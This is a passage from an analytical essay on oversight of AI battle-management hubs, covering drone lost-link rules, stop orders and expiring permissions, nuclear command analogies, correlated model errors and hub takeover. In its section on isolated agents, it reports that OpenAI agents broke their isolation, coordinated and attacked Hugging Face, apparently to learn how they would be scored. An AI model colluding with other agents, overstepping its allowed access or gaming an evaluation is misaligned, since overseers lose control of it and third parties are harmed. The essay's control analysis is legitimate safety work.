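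The directive covers software that ranks targets if it is part of a missile system, but not if the same software runs in a separate program and sends its ranking to an officer, who then orders the missile to fire. A hub like Maven is advisory in this sense, so the directive does not cover it, even though its rankings can influence thousands of strikes and a single missile's software influences one.

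The line made sense when advice meant a map or a calculation that an officer could check. It rests on the presumption that whoever makes the final decision has used independent judgment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that the software "structures the decision space before the human enters it". The law of war still applies to the officer's decision, and the Pentagon can still test Maven thoroughly under other rules. But an officer may follow every rule for approving strikes without knowing anything about the targets the software left off the list.

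Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. One named person would be accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. People would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, and lawyers would review the software as a means of warfare. The target reviews would take many people, but not an absurd number. If there were four stages and each review took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 2,000 working hours, or 167 people each working one 12-hour shift.

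They also want the systems to preserve logs and a readable record of the AI's reasoning, so that an investigator can see why it recommended a target. Logging inputs, outputs and approvals is ordinary engineering. The record of reasoning is less dependable, because researchers have found that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. To check whether a building was a barracks, an auditor would do better to look at a recent photograph of it than to read the model's explanation.

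## Does switching off the hub stop the force?

Switching off the hub does not necessarily stop the force. Each platform then follows its lost-link rule, the instruction for what to do when it no longer hears from its controller.

Switching off Maven would slow the American force down and send staff back to their older systems, but the ships and aircraft would keep fighting because most of them still have crews. If a destroyer's screens go blank, its captain can call headquarters and ask what happened, whereas a drone can only follow its programmed rule. As more weapons operate without crews, the off-switch matters more and becomes harder to design.

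### What a drone does in silence

Suppose a drone has orders to strike a missile launcher and is ten minutes away when the hub stops transmitting. The drone's designers have four basic choices for what it does next.

- It can return to base along a route that someone loaded before takeoff.
- It can hold, circling at a set point until the link comes back or the fuel runs out.
- It can finish its last order, strike the launcher and then go home.
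- It can act alone, which means striking the launcher and then choosing further targets itself.

Drones already in service use several of these rules. Unmanned aircraft that lose their control link typically fly a pre-programmed route back to base, according to a NASA paper by Fern and colleagues, but procedures vary widely between aircraft and missions. A US Air Force procedure for the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, sends it to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" to wait. *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), a manual from the drone maker Skydio, describes a drone that continues an automated task until a timer runs out, then flies the return route its operator chose before the flight.

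Another manual, DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, covers a tactical drone that by default continues its mission when it loses its data link. The company expects the link to drop on stealth flights, when the drone avoids radio transmissions that could reveal it. Because link loss is normal on these flights, the drone cannot treat it as an order to stop. Armed drones deep in enemy territory have the same reason to avoid transmitting, so their designers will be tempted to choose the same default.

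| Lost-link rule | If overseers switch off the hub | If an enemy destroys the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The attack ends and the drones come home | The enemy has cleared the sky of drones |
| Hold | The attack ends, but drones may run out of fuel | The drones wait uselessly and make easy targets |
| Finish the last order | Every strike already ordered goes ahead | The enemy suffers those strikes and then gets a pause |
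| Act alone | The attack continues, and overseers may have lost their way to stop it | The force fights on, without coordination |

The cases in the two columns need different rules, but the drone may be unable to distinguish them. Its receiver can sometimes detect jamming as noise, but it receives no signal whether the hub has been bombed, its own overseers have unplugged it or its supplier has cut off service.

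### Easy to disarm or hard to stop

If a force stops fighting when it loses its hub, an enemy can also stop it by disabling the hub. If 1,000 drones fly home whenever the hub is silent for five minutes, an enemy can send them home with one successful missile strike on the hub or five minutes of effective jamming. A force that keeps fighting without its hub is much harder to disarm, but its own overseers can't stop it by switching the hub off. Doing so may even make things worse, because the hub was also the channel for any order to halt.

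An intruder could also exploit the lost-link rule. If the hub sends out software updates, whoever controls it could change "return" to "continue" on every drone. Switching off the hub would then trigger the intruder's rule. Designers could prevent this by letting only a ground crew change the rule, and only before takeoff, but then nobody could correct a bad rule in flight.

What overseers want may also depend on what has gone wrong. If the hub is compromised but the weapons are sound, they want the force to carry on under human command. If the weapons themselves are attacking the wrong people, they want everything to stop. With crewed platforms, unplugging the hub is a fairly good way to keep the force operating under human command. With uncrewed ones, carrying on requires another controller to take over, and stopping requires a rule that makes the force easy to disarm.

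### Stop orders and expiring permissions

The most obvious way around the problem is for overseers to send each drone a digitally signed stop order. A drone that received no signal would keep going. A hard-coded off-switch could carry out the order even if the drone's AI model did not act on it.

However, a stop order only stops the drones that receive it. If it reaches 95 percent of 1,000 drones, 50 keep fighting, and repeating it may not help if those 50 are behind a mountain, under jamming or keeping radio silence. The order also needs a channel that does not run through the hub, because an intruder there could block it. An enemy who stole the key used to sign stop orders could halt the whole force. Even without the key, an enemy could record a genuine stop order and broadcast it again a month later, unless each order carries a date or number that the drones check.

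The opposite approach is to make permission to fight expire. Each drone would carry a signed permission that lasts for a fixed time, and overseers would have to keep renewing it. They could stop the force by letting the permissions expire, without having to get a message through. An enemy who destroyed the hub would also disarm the force, but only once the last permission ran out.

The weakness is that the same number determines both the overseers' delay and the enemy's. The table uses the pace of the first day of the Iran war, about 42 targets an hour, on the assumption that the force could maintain that pace without the hub.

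| How long a permission lasts | Strikes still possible after the last renewal | Silence the enemy needs to disarm the force |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 42 | 1 hour |
| 6 hours | 250 | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 24 hours |

A backup hub makes it easier to choose how long the permission should last. If the backup could take over within 30 minutes, a one-hour permission would cover the interruption, and a longer one would mostly add risk. But an enemy able to destroy one hub may also destroy its backup. And if drones accept orders from a backup whenever the main hub goes quiet, an intruder can jam the main hub and pose as the backup.

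Expiry also fails if the hub renews its own permissions, because an intruder or a misaligned AI that takes over the hub can extend them forever. Somebody outside the hub has to hold the renewal key, but an enemy can then disarm the force by killing that person or cutting them off. The drones also need clocks that an enemy cannot turn back.

### The always/never problem

Nuclear forces have faced a version of this dilemma since the 1950s. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise.

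Narang (2020), a study of smaller nuclear powers, describes two classic responses. Under assertive control, national leaders keep the ability to fire to themselves, which protects the "never". But an enemy could kill the leaders, and the weapons might then not be fired. Some states cannot risk having their force "fail impotent", in Narang's phrase. Under delegative control, leaders decide in advance to give commanders the ability to fire. This protects the "always", but a commander could then fire by mistake or without permission.

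Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that delegating early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses the other's red lines, because the steps that keep weapons ready for use also remove barriers against unwanted use.

In the Institute for Security and Technology talk *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), Narang objects to sorting countries into these two categories. Every nuclear state hands over the ability to fire at some point, and states differ in when they do it. Narang also separates ability from authority, since an officer may have the means to launch a weapon without having permission. Similarly, a drone that can find and attack a target without contacting anyone is physically able to do so even if its written rules forbid it.

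The United States once leaned quite far toward "always". Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* traces the history of pre-delegation, in which a president authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. The title comes from instructions President Eisenhower approved in the 1950s for cases when there was no time for a presidential decision. Up to seven senior commanders held some of this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

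These instructions were lost-link rules for people, and some were crude. One plan, Project Furtherance, provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, under certain circumstances, if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders aim the response at only one of the two countries and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Anyone who writes such a rule has to guess what will be happening when contact is lost, and the first guess can be badly wrong.

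Feaver and Geers note that pre-delegating launch authority is simple and nearly free, while a communications network that could survive any attack would be ruinously expensive. But a commander who can act after losing contact with the president must be able to send launch orders that look genuine to everyone below, so the system depends on that commander's integrity. In theory, the authority returns to the president as soon as contact is restored, but Feaver and Geers doubt that this would go smoothly in a fast-moving crisis.

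### Codes, defensive weapons and the Dead Hand

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, so a rogue officer or a thief who has the weapon still can't use it. Such locks conflict with pre-delegation, which gives an officer written authority in advance to use the weapon. If only the president's staff have the code and an enemy kills them, the officer can't act on that authority. If the officer has the code too, the lock no longer restrains the officer.

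An expiring permission works like a permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, except that it relocks itself. A nuclear weapon can stay locked for decades without losing its value, but a missile battery under attack may have only a minute to respond. Locks therefore suit drones on long-range strikes much better than they suit air defenses.

Another way out is to give different weapons different rules. Feaver and Geers think the case for nuclear pre-delegation was much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air-defense missiles. These had to be used quickly to be of any use, and most would have exploded over the United States and Canada instead of enemy territory. A force built around a hub could likewise let air-defense batteries defend themselves if they lost contact with the hub, while its strike drones went home. Destroying the hub would then pause the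 force's attacks but leave it able to defend itself.

The split would not make cut-off weapons safe. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had poor links to headquarters and was following its rules for self-defense. The categories also overlap. A drone that bombs an enemy launcher before the launcher can fire is defending someone, and a commander who wanted more freedom could label many weapons defensive.

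The Soviet Union went further to ensure that it could always retaliate. It built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to strike back even after an enemy had killed its leaders. By most published accounts, lost contact with the General Staff was necessary for a launch but not enough. Officials first had to activate Perimeter in a crisis, and its sensors then had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If all these conditions were met, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

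Designers of a battle manager could borrow the idea of checking silence against other evidence. A drone might keep fighting only if officials had declared a state of war and its sensors, or other drones, had detected an attack on the hub. But a missile strike on a data center is harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion, and to a drone hundreds of miles away it can look much like a power cut. Overseers might also need to switch off a misbehaving hub during a war, with real explosions all around it. The drones could then mistake the shutdown for an enemy strike and keep fighting.

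### Iraq's air defenses after the hub fell

Iraq lost much of its air-defense hub in January 1991. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) describes the network, called KARI (the French name for Iraq spelled backward), as a French-built computer system that became fully operational in 1987 and in which Baghdad made the crucial decisions. Baghdad oversaw sector centers in hardened shelters, smaller centers that directed fighters and missiles, and more than a hundred radar and reporting posts. The designers had planned for modest raids from Iran or Israel, but the American-led coalition came mostly from the south and in far greater numbers.

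On the first night, stealth aircraft bombed the centers. Small drones that looked like bombers on radar drew the defenders' attention, and coalition aircraft fired missiles that home in on radar signals. The planners wanted to stop each center from working, whether or not they destroyed it. Three bombs hit the Tallil center in two days, and its staff seem to have abandoned it, although inspectors later found that none of the bombs had penetrated the operations area. A center in Kuwait also fell out of use early. But the Kirkuk center was never down for more than a few days, and some links between sites probably lasted until the end of the war.

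The missile batteries kept firing throughout the 43-day war, but mostly without radar guidance. In the last four weeks they launched nearly 480 radar-guided missiles, and coalition aircrews judged that only about 15 percent were being guided. Radar-guided missiles shot down or damaged eight coalition aircraft in the first six days, but only five more in the rest of the war.

Besides losing the hub, crews risked being hit by a radar-homing missile whenever they kept their radar on to guide a missile of their own. Radar-homing missiles knocked a radar off the air only 25 to 30 percent of the time, but the risk was enough to make crews hesitate. The Kirkuk center was soon back at work and still could not handle the American raids from Turkey, so keeping a hub running did not guarantee an effective defense either.

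Other parts of the force depended on KARI to different degrees. Iraq's 8,000 or so anti-aircraft guns were reportedly not tied into the network at all and could operate independently, according to Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*. They fired barrages in preset directions instead of aiming at particular aircraft. Together with heat-seeking missiles, the guns caused about 71 percent of the coalition's aircraft losses and damage, the US Air Force survey found. They also led the coalition to bomb from above 15,000 feet, which made its unguided bombs less accurate.

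Iraqi fighter pilots, at the other extreme, relied on controllers on the ground and showed little initiative in the air. By the ninth day, the Iraqi air force was flying fewer than five missions a day. Much of this was probably policy, since Iraq's leaders wanted to keep their aircraft safe in shelters. Pilot training was also poor.

Losing much of its hub helped make Iraq's force ineffective, but silencing Baghdad would not have stopped the batteries, because crews went on launching missiles for six weeks. The coalition only needed those missiles to miss, and it largely succeeded. The weapons that coped best without the hub were also the least discriminating, which suggests that a cut-off force may not fight carefully. The comparison with drones is limited because Iraq's batteries had human crews defending their own country, and no overseer ever ordered them to stop.

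### Command posts in Ukraine

Iraq's centers were fixed buildings, and its enemy had months to study them. The war in Ukraine suggests that field headquarters are vulnerable too. American University cites Russia's "Graveyard of Command Posts" there as an example of what happens to a static headquarters when an opponent can mass artillery, missiles and drones against it. A larger headquarters is easier to hit, and its radios help reveal its location. The command posts are the bright red areas in a satellite image of the electronic emissions from an American brigade training in California.

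These losses are evidence that headquarters are physically exposed, but weaker evidence of what a force does after losing one. A field headquarters commands only part of an army, and Russia went on fighting. A hub spread across many data centers would be harder to destroy than a cluster of tents and trucks, but its forward nodes would still emit radio signals like any other headquarters. A military that expects to lose such nodes regularly will want platforms that keep fighting without contact with the hub, and its overseers could not stop those platforms by switching the hub off.

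### What it costs to pull the plug

Even a reliable off-switch helps only if someone uses it, and using it in a war would weaken the force. If a force has cut its targeting staff as far as the Army did in its exercises and switches off its hub, 20 people have to do the work of 2,000. They would probably miss many moving targets, and perhaps incoming missiles too.

The decision can be written as a simple rule. Stopping is worthwhile if

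chance the hub is compromised > cost of a needless stop / (cost of a needless stop + harm that a justified stop prevents)

Suppose switching off a compromised hub prevents 99 units of harm. In peacetime, a needless stop might cause 1 unit of harm, so overseers should switch off the hub once the chance of compromise exceeds 1 percent. In a war, a needless stop might cause 66 units, so they should wait until the chance exceeds 40 percent. These numbers are invented, but the threshold generally rises with the harm a needless stop would do. Overseers therefore have the most reason to leave the hub running when the force is busiest, even if an intruder or a misaligned AI may be controlling it.

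The overseers also have to estimate that chance, and much of their evidence comes from the hub, which could show them a normal screen even if it were compromised. A strange order might come from an intrusion, a software fault or a clever plan that they don't yet understand. An officer who stops the hub by mistake may be blamed for a lost battle, but can defend waiting by saying that the evidence was unclear.

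Two recent American cases suggest how strong the pressure to continue can be. The Iran campaign went on for another month after evidence emerged that American forces had hit the school in Minab, and the Army held its NGC2 exercise on schedule ten days after the memo on the prototype's security. Neither case required switching off a hub, and commanders had arguments for going ahead in both. But they continued the campaign after a terrible mistake, and they held the exercise even though delaying it would have done far less harm than a delay in wartime.

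Overseers could more easily order a partial shutdown, such as suspending the function that assigns weapons while keeping the shared map, or halting strikes in one region. This works if they know which part has gone wrong. If an intruder has tampered with the map, keeping it running could be the worst choice.

Regular practice would also make it less disruptive for crewed units to lose the hub, whether their own officers switch it off or an enemy strike disables it. A force that spends one day a month working without its hub would find out which units can't cope, and its officers would be less afraid to switch it off. But the force would have to keep enough trained people to do the hub's work by hand, and cutting that staff was one of the main attractions of having a hub.

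## Are many separate platforms really independent?

Dividing a force into separate groups protects it only if the groups do not all fail together. A common-cause failure is one flaw or event that disables or corrupts several supposedly separate units at once. One supplier's update might carry tampered code to every group, or an enemy might find a paint pattern that fools every group's vision model. The case against a hub is much stronger if such failures are rare, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how rare they need to be.

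### Ten groups or one hub

Suppose a force can either put all its drones under one well-guarded hub or split them into ten equal groups, each less well guarded than the hub. In a given war, an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over the hub. Because the groups have weaker guards, the attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking over any one of them, but would need to take over six to overpower the rest.

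If the groups fall independently, the binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k of them fall.

chance of exactly k = (ways to choose k groups from ten) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10 − k)

There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten groups fall. Multiplying 210 by 0.05^6 and 0.95^4 gives a chance of about 2.7 in a million that exactly six fall. Adding the much smaller chances of losing seven, eight, nine or ten groups brings the total to just under 3 in a million, compared with 10,000 in a million for the hub.

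By other measures the ten groups do worse. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10), and the force loses 5 percent of its drones on average, compared with 1 percent for the hub. Splitting the force therefore trades a small chance of losing every drone for a large chance of losing a small share of them. Most governments would accept that trade unless a tenth of the drones could cause a catastrophe on their own, such as a nuclear war.

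### One flaw in all ten groups

Now suppose that a tenth of each group's risk comes from a flaw that all ten share, such as a bug in a radio that every drone carries. Each group still has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, but half a percentage point of that is the chance that someone exploits the shared flaw and compromises all ten groups at once.

chance of losing the force = c + (1 − c) × T

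Here c is the chance that the shared flaw takes effect, and T is the binomial chance that six or more groups fail for separate reasons. T is now about 1.5 in a million, so c accounts for nearly all the risk.

| Share of each group's risk that comes from the common flaw | Chance that six or more groups fall | Chance that at least one falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003% | 40% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 40% |
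| 10% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 1% | 34% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 25% |

At 20 percent, the ten groups are as likely to be lost as the hub. This break-even share is the hub's risk divided by one group's risk (1 percent / 5 percent). If each group were as well guarded as the hub, the groups could share every flaw and still be no more likely to be lost than the hub. If each group had a 20 percent chance of being lost, a shared portion of 5 percent would cancel the benefit of splitting the force.

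The formula assumes that a common flaw affects every group or none, whereas a real one might affect four groups and miss six. The beta-binomial formula allows for such partial overlaps and gives nearly the same answer. Both formulas reach the hub's 1 percent at a correlation of about 0.2 between groups, where 0 means that the fall of one group makes the fall of another no more likely and 1 means that they always fall together.

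The number of groups the attacker needs matters much more. Six is a natural choice if the other four would fight, but a coup plotter who can keep the others idle may need far fewer.

| Groups the attacker needs | Chance of getting them, if groups fall independently |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0003% |
| 4 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 40% |

If three compromised groups are enough, ten perfectly independent groups are slightly riskier than the hub. So the case for separation depends on the groups being independent and on the loyal ones being willing and able to resist.

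The formula also leaves out how one break-in affects later ones. An attacker who takes one group may find passwords or codes there that help with the next, but the first break-in may also raise an alarm that makes the remaining groups harder to take.

### Programs that fail together

The classic test of independence used missile-defense software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

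Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

The students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. For instance, three radar points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. They had not copied from each other, since programs from different universities shared failures. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these failures, because an earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities.

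Supporters of writing several versions criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The tenfold figure may not apply to other software, because the programs were short and most of the students had little professional experience.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 AI models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. More than half of the 48 made no mistakes in a million cases. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical error.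 They drew the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in threes, so that two correct programs could overrule a faulty one. This cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the trios never failed. But their figures imply that the remaining trios failed about 416 times each on average. Voting had removed the errors peculiar to single programs, including one that failed more than 10,000 times, but had barely reduced the error that programs shared. Similarly, a force of separate groups should be well protected against a flaw in one group but poorly protected against a flaw that most of them share.

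Using different AI models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 medium-difficulty problems. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 percent when all five came from one model. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits. This is worrying for a battle manager because an enemy will look for such inputs.

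### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

One argument for buying military AI from several suppliers is that their models will have different flaws. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two sets of multiple-choice answers. In the first, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, which covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

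Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and two people would probably choose it too. After allowing for differences such as accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that the agreement rate was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

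*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the paper started from a measure that removes this effect.

similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both be wrong on 1 percent, so they would match on 82 percent. If they actually match on 91 percent, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models were more similar to each other.

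The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' actual accuracy. This weakens the proposal that AI systems from different projects should monitor each other, because a monitor may approve errors it would have made itself.

Most results from 2026 suggest that models from different companies make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) looks at models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and those of Google's Gemini models with each other had 0.40, so changing company did not make the errors more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at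 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now quite old.

A simple formula shows how little a large number of similar advisers can add.

effective number of independent models = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the errors of different models correlated at 0.59. At that correlation, 30 models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Ten suppliers whose models' errors correlated at 0.42 would be equivalent to about two independent suppliers.

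Some models make different errors, however. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models on 62 tasks. Most of the models had almost the same pattern of errors, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the errors of the two best, a Claude model from Anthropic and a Gemini model from Google, had a correlation of only 0.12. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models also barely overlapped with those of open models (0.07), but the open models were weaker.

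A supplier's name is a poor guide to which models will make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test in which an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the first judge than one from the same family. Pairing a model that tended to withhold verdicts with one that gave them readily did help. The test covered only six arrangements, but it suggests that a military buying from several suppliers should measure how much their models' errors overlap before counting the models as independent.

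A correlation of 0.42 is about twice the break-even level in the example of the ten groups, but it shouldn't be put straight into that formula because it measures wrong answers on a quiz, not captured drone groups. Shared errors matter most when an attacker uses deception, since a trick that makes one model label an ambulance as a missile launcher may well work on the others. They have little to do with the risk from stolen passwords, which depends on whether the groups share networks, contractors and administrators. The argument depends on how often the same attacker would compromise separate military units, and nobody has published a measure of that.

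### The limits of testing

A force cannot easily test whether its platforms are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. By a common rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/n. To show that an attacker would take six of the ten groups fewer than 3 times in a million, the force would need a million realistic attempts to seize them, all unsuccessful.

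Testing was also central to a 1985 argument about battle managers. Two years earlier, President Reagan had proposed a defense against nuclear missiles, much of it in orbit. The managers of the program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (popularly called "Star Wars"), asked a panel of computing experts how to build the battle-management software. The panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, answered in *Summer Study 1985* (1985).

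The panel thought the software was feasible, but not with the designs that contractors had shown it. Those designs followed an earlier report that described an ideal system in which every sensor and weapon had all the information it might need. The panel preferred loosely linked "battle groups" of satellites that could act on local information. Its proposal kept central command authority and one overall assessment of the situation, making it an early approach similar to the middle position between a hub and full separation.

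Loose links would make the software simpler, limit the damage from an error, and make the system testable. Nobody can test a missile defense at full scale short of a war, so engineers have to predict its performance from tests of its parts. The panel pointed out that planners already did this with offensive missiles. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about four in five to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

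The panel estimated that tight coordination, which stops two stations from shooting at the same target, would improve performance by about 20 percent. It called this gain slight, which is debatable. If a tightly coordinated defense stopped 900 of 1,000 warheads, a defense without that 20 percent gain would stop 750, and 250 would get through instead of 100. For drones with conventional weapons, a similar loss of performance might be acceptable if it made the force harder to seize.

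The computer scientist David Parnas had resigned from the panel in June 1985, before it finished its report. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* contains the eight short essays that Parnas sent with the resignation letter to explain why the software would not be trustworthy. Parnas later also rejected the case for loosely linked stations, arguing that they would not really be independent. They would need each other's data to tell warheads from decoys. Debris from one station's hit could also confuse another's sensors, and a station that failed would leave more targets for its neighbors. A station that worked perfectly when tested alone might therefore fail when operating with others.

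The two sides were partly arguing about different things. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz (1986) complained on the panel's behalf that Parnas and another critic were responding to their own concerns rather than to its report. The United States never built the full system, so the question was never settled in battle.

Parnas's objection applies to drones too, because two groups that exchange no messages still share a battlefield. If an enemy jams a radio band that both groups use, both lose radio contact. If one group loses its drones, the neighboring group has to cover more of the front with the same number of drones. But Parnas's examples concern malfunction and overload, and it is harder to see how debris or jamming alone would give an attacker command of a second group. Separation probably works better against capture than against ordinary failure, as long as the groups do not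 share the software and accounts through which someone could capture them.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Separate units can also make contact after they are deployed. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, so the counts are approximate.

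OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how they would be scored. Nobody had told them to cooperate, but more than 50 were in contact within a few hours of the first message. Some later risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

This is a different kind of dependence from a shared flaw. The binomial formula assumes that one group's fall does not affect the others, but here each agent that made contact could pass on what it had learned. Someone who assumed the 1,200 agents were independent would have calculated a near-zero chance that 700 of them would decide to attack the same company.

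The incident also weakens the argument that a misaligned AI would struggle to find allies in a force divided among several systems. These agents found each other and agreed on a plan without human help.

The agents were unusually similar, however. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes most of the activity to a single internal model and only about 5 percent to a second. All the agents worked for the same company on the same test, and many had the same goal. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most apparently never took part. Systems from rival suppliers with different tasks might have much less reason to cooperate, and the incident is not evidence that they would.

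The evidence better supports the view that a force should monitor whether its battle groups stay separate and not just assume they do. Monitoring will be difficult because the groups need some contact to avoid attacking the same target. Every link that allows this contact could also carry a bad instruction, or an invitation, from one group to the next.

### When extra guards make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against relying on numbers. In a 2004 article on protecting nuclear sites, he gave three arguments that adding guards can reduce security.

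The first problem is that any guard might be working for the other side. If each guard has a 2 percent chance of being a traitor, and one traitor is enough to let a thief in, the risk is about 10 percent with five guards and 33 percent with twenty. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her. Machines have a milder version of this problem. Knight and Leveson mention in a footnote that redundant hardware can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail.

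Sagan's second reason is that people make less effort when they know others are on duty. His third is that extra protection can make leaders feel safe enough to take more risks.

All three problems could affect a force with ten separate groups. Ten groups need ten sets of administrators, so a foreign spy agency has more people to bribe. That helps the attacker a great deal if compromising one group is enough, but little if it needs six. Ten security teams may each see one odd message and assume that another team will report it. A government that believed its divided force was safe from a coup might also replace its soldiers with machines sooner.

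Extra guards still help when they are hard to corrupt together and each has a clear duty to report. Simply adding more helps much less. In the example with a 20 percent shared flaw, if there were twenty groups instead of ten and the attacker needed twelve of them, the chance of losing the force would still be 1 percent. Halving the shared part of the risk would halve that chance.

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers look for ways all their backups could fail together, then change the design to prevent those failures, rather than relying on chance to make the backups different. A military could do the same by listing everything its groups have in common, such as a radio, a cloud provider, an update server, an AI model or a contractor with access to every base. It could then count how many groups an attacker would gain by controlling each item. If any item would give an attacker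 six or more groups, the force already has something close to a hub, even if its organization chart shows separate groups.

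## How easily can a hub be taken over, and by whom?

The attacker's 1 percent chance of taking over the hub in the example of the ten groups was invented. Nobody can replace it with a real figure, because there is no publicly known case of anyone seizing a whole force through its battle manager. The best evidence comes from systems that resemble a hub in some respect, such as telephone networks, a satellite internet service and the language model inside Maven. This evidence suggests that the difficulty depends heavily on who is trying. An intruder has to break in, a supplier already has a way in, and a lawful superior may only have to give an order.

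### Spies who used the supervisors' access

Telephone companies in many countries must give the police a way to listen to a suspect's calls when a court approves. This is similar to supervising a hub, because a few authorized people can observe a huge system from one place. Spies have exploited such access at least twice.

In March 2005, Greece's prime minister learned that someone was tapping the mobile phones of the prime minister, the mayor of Athens and at least 100 other prominent people. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) lists the defense minister and top military officials among the victims. Schneier (2007), in *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, described it as the abuse of a system meant to let the police eavesdrop. A malfunction, rather than a check on who was listening, led to the discovery. Vodafone, the phone company, had asked the manufacturer of its switches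 to look into some odd but apparently harmless failures.

The second case was much larger. Hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom the US government links to China, got into at least nine American telecom companies and dozens abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). At several of the American firms, they breached the systems that hold police wiretap requests. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said in a joint statement, quoted by TechTarget, that the hackers copied some information covered by court orders. The hackers also stole call records and read the private messages of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

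EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, argues that the hack succeeded by exploiting the wiretap systems that the law requires. But a senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) called those systems just one of several targets. There is good public evidence that the spies reached the wiretap systems, but much weaker evidence that they got in through those systems.

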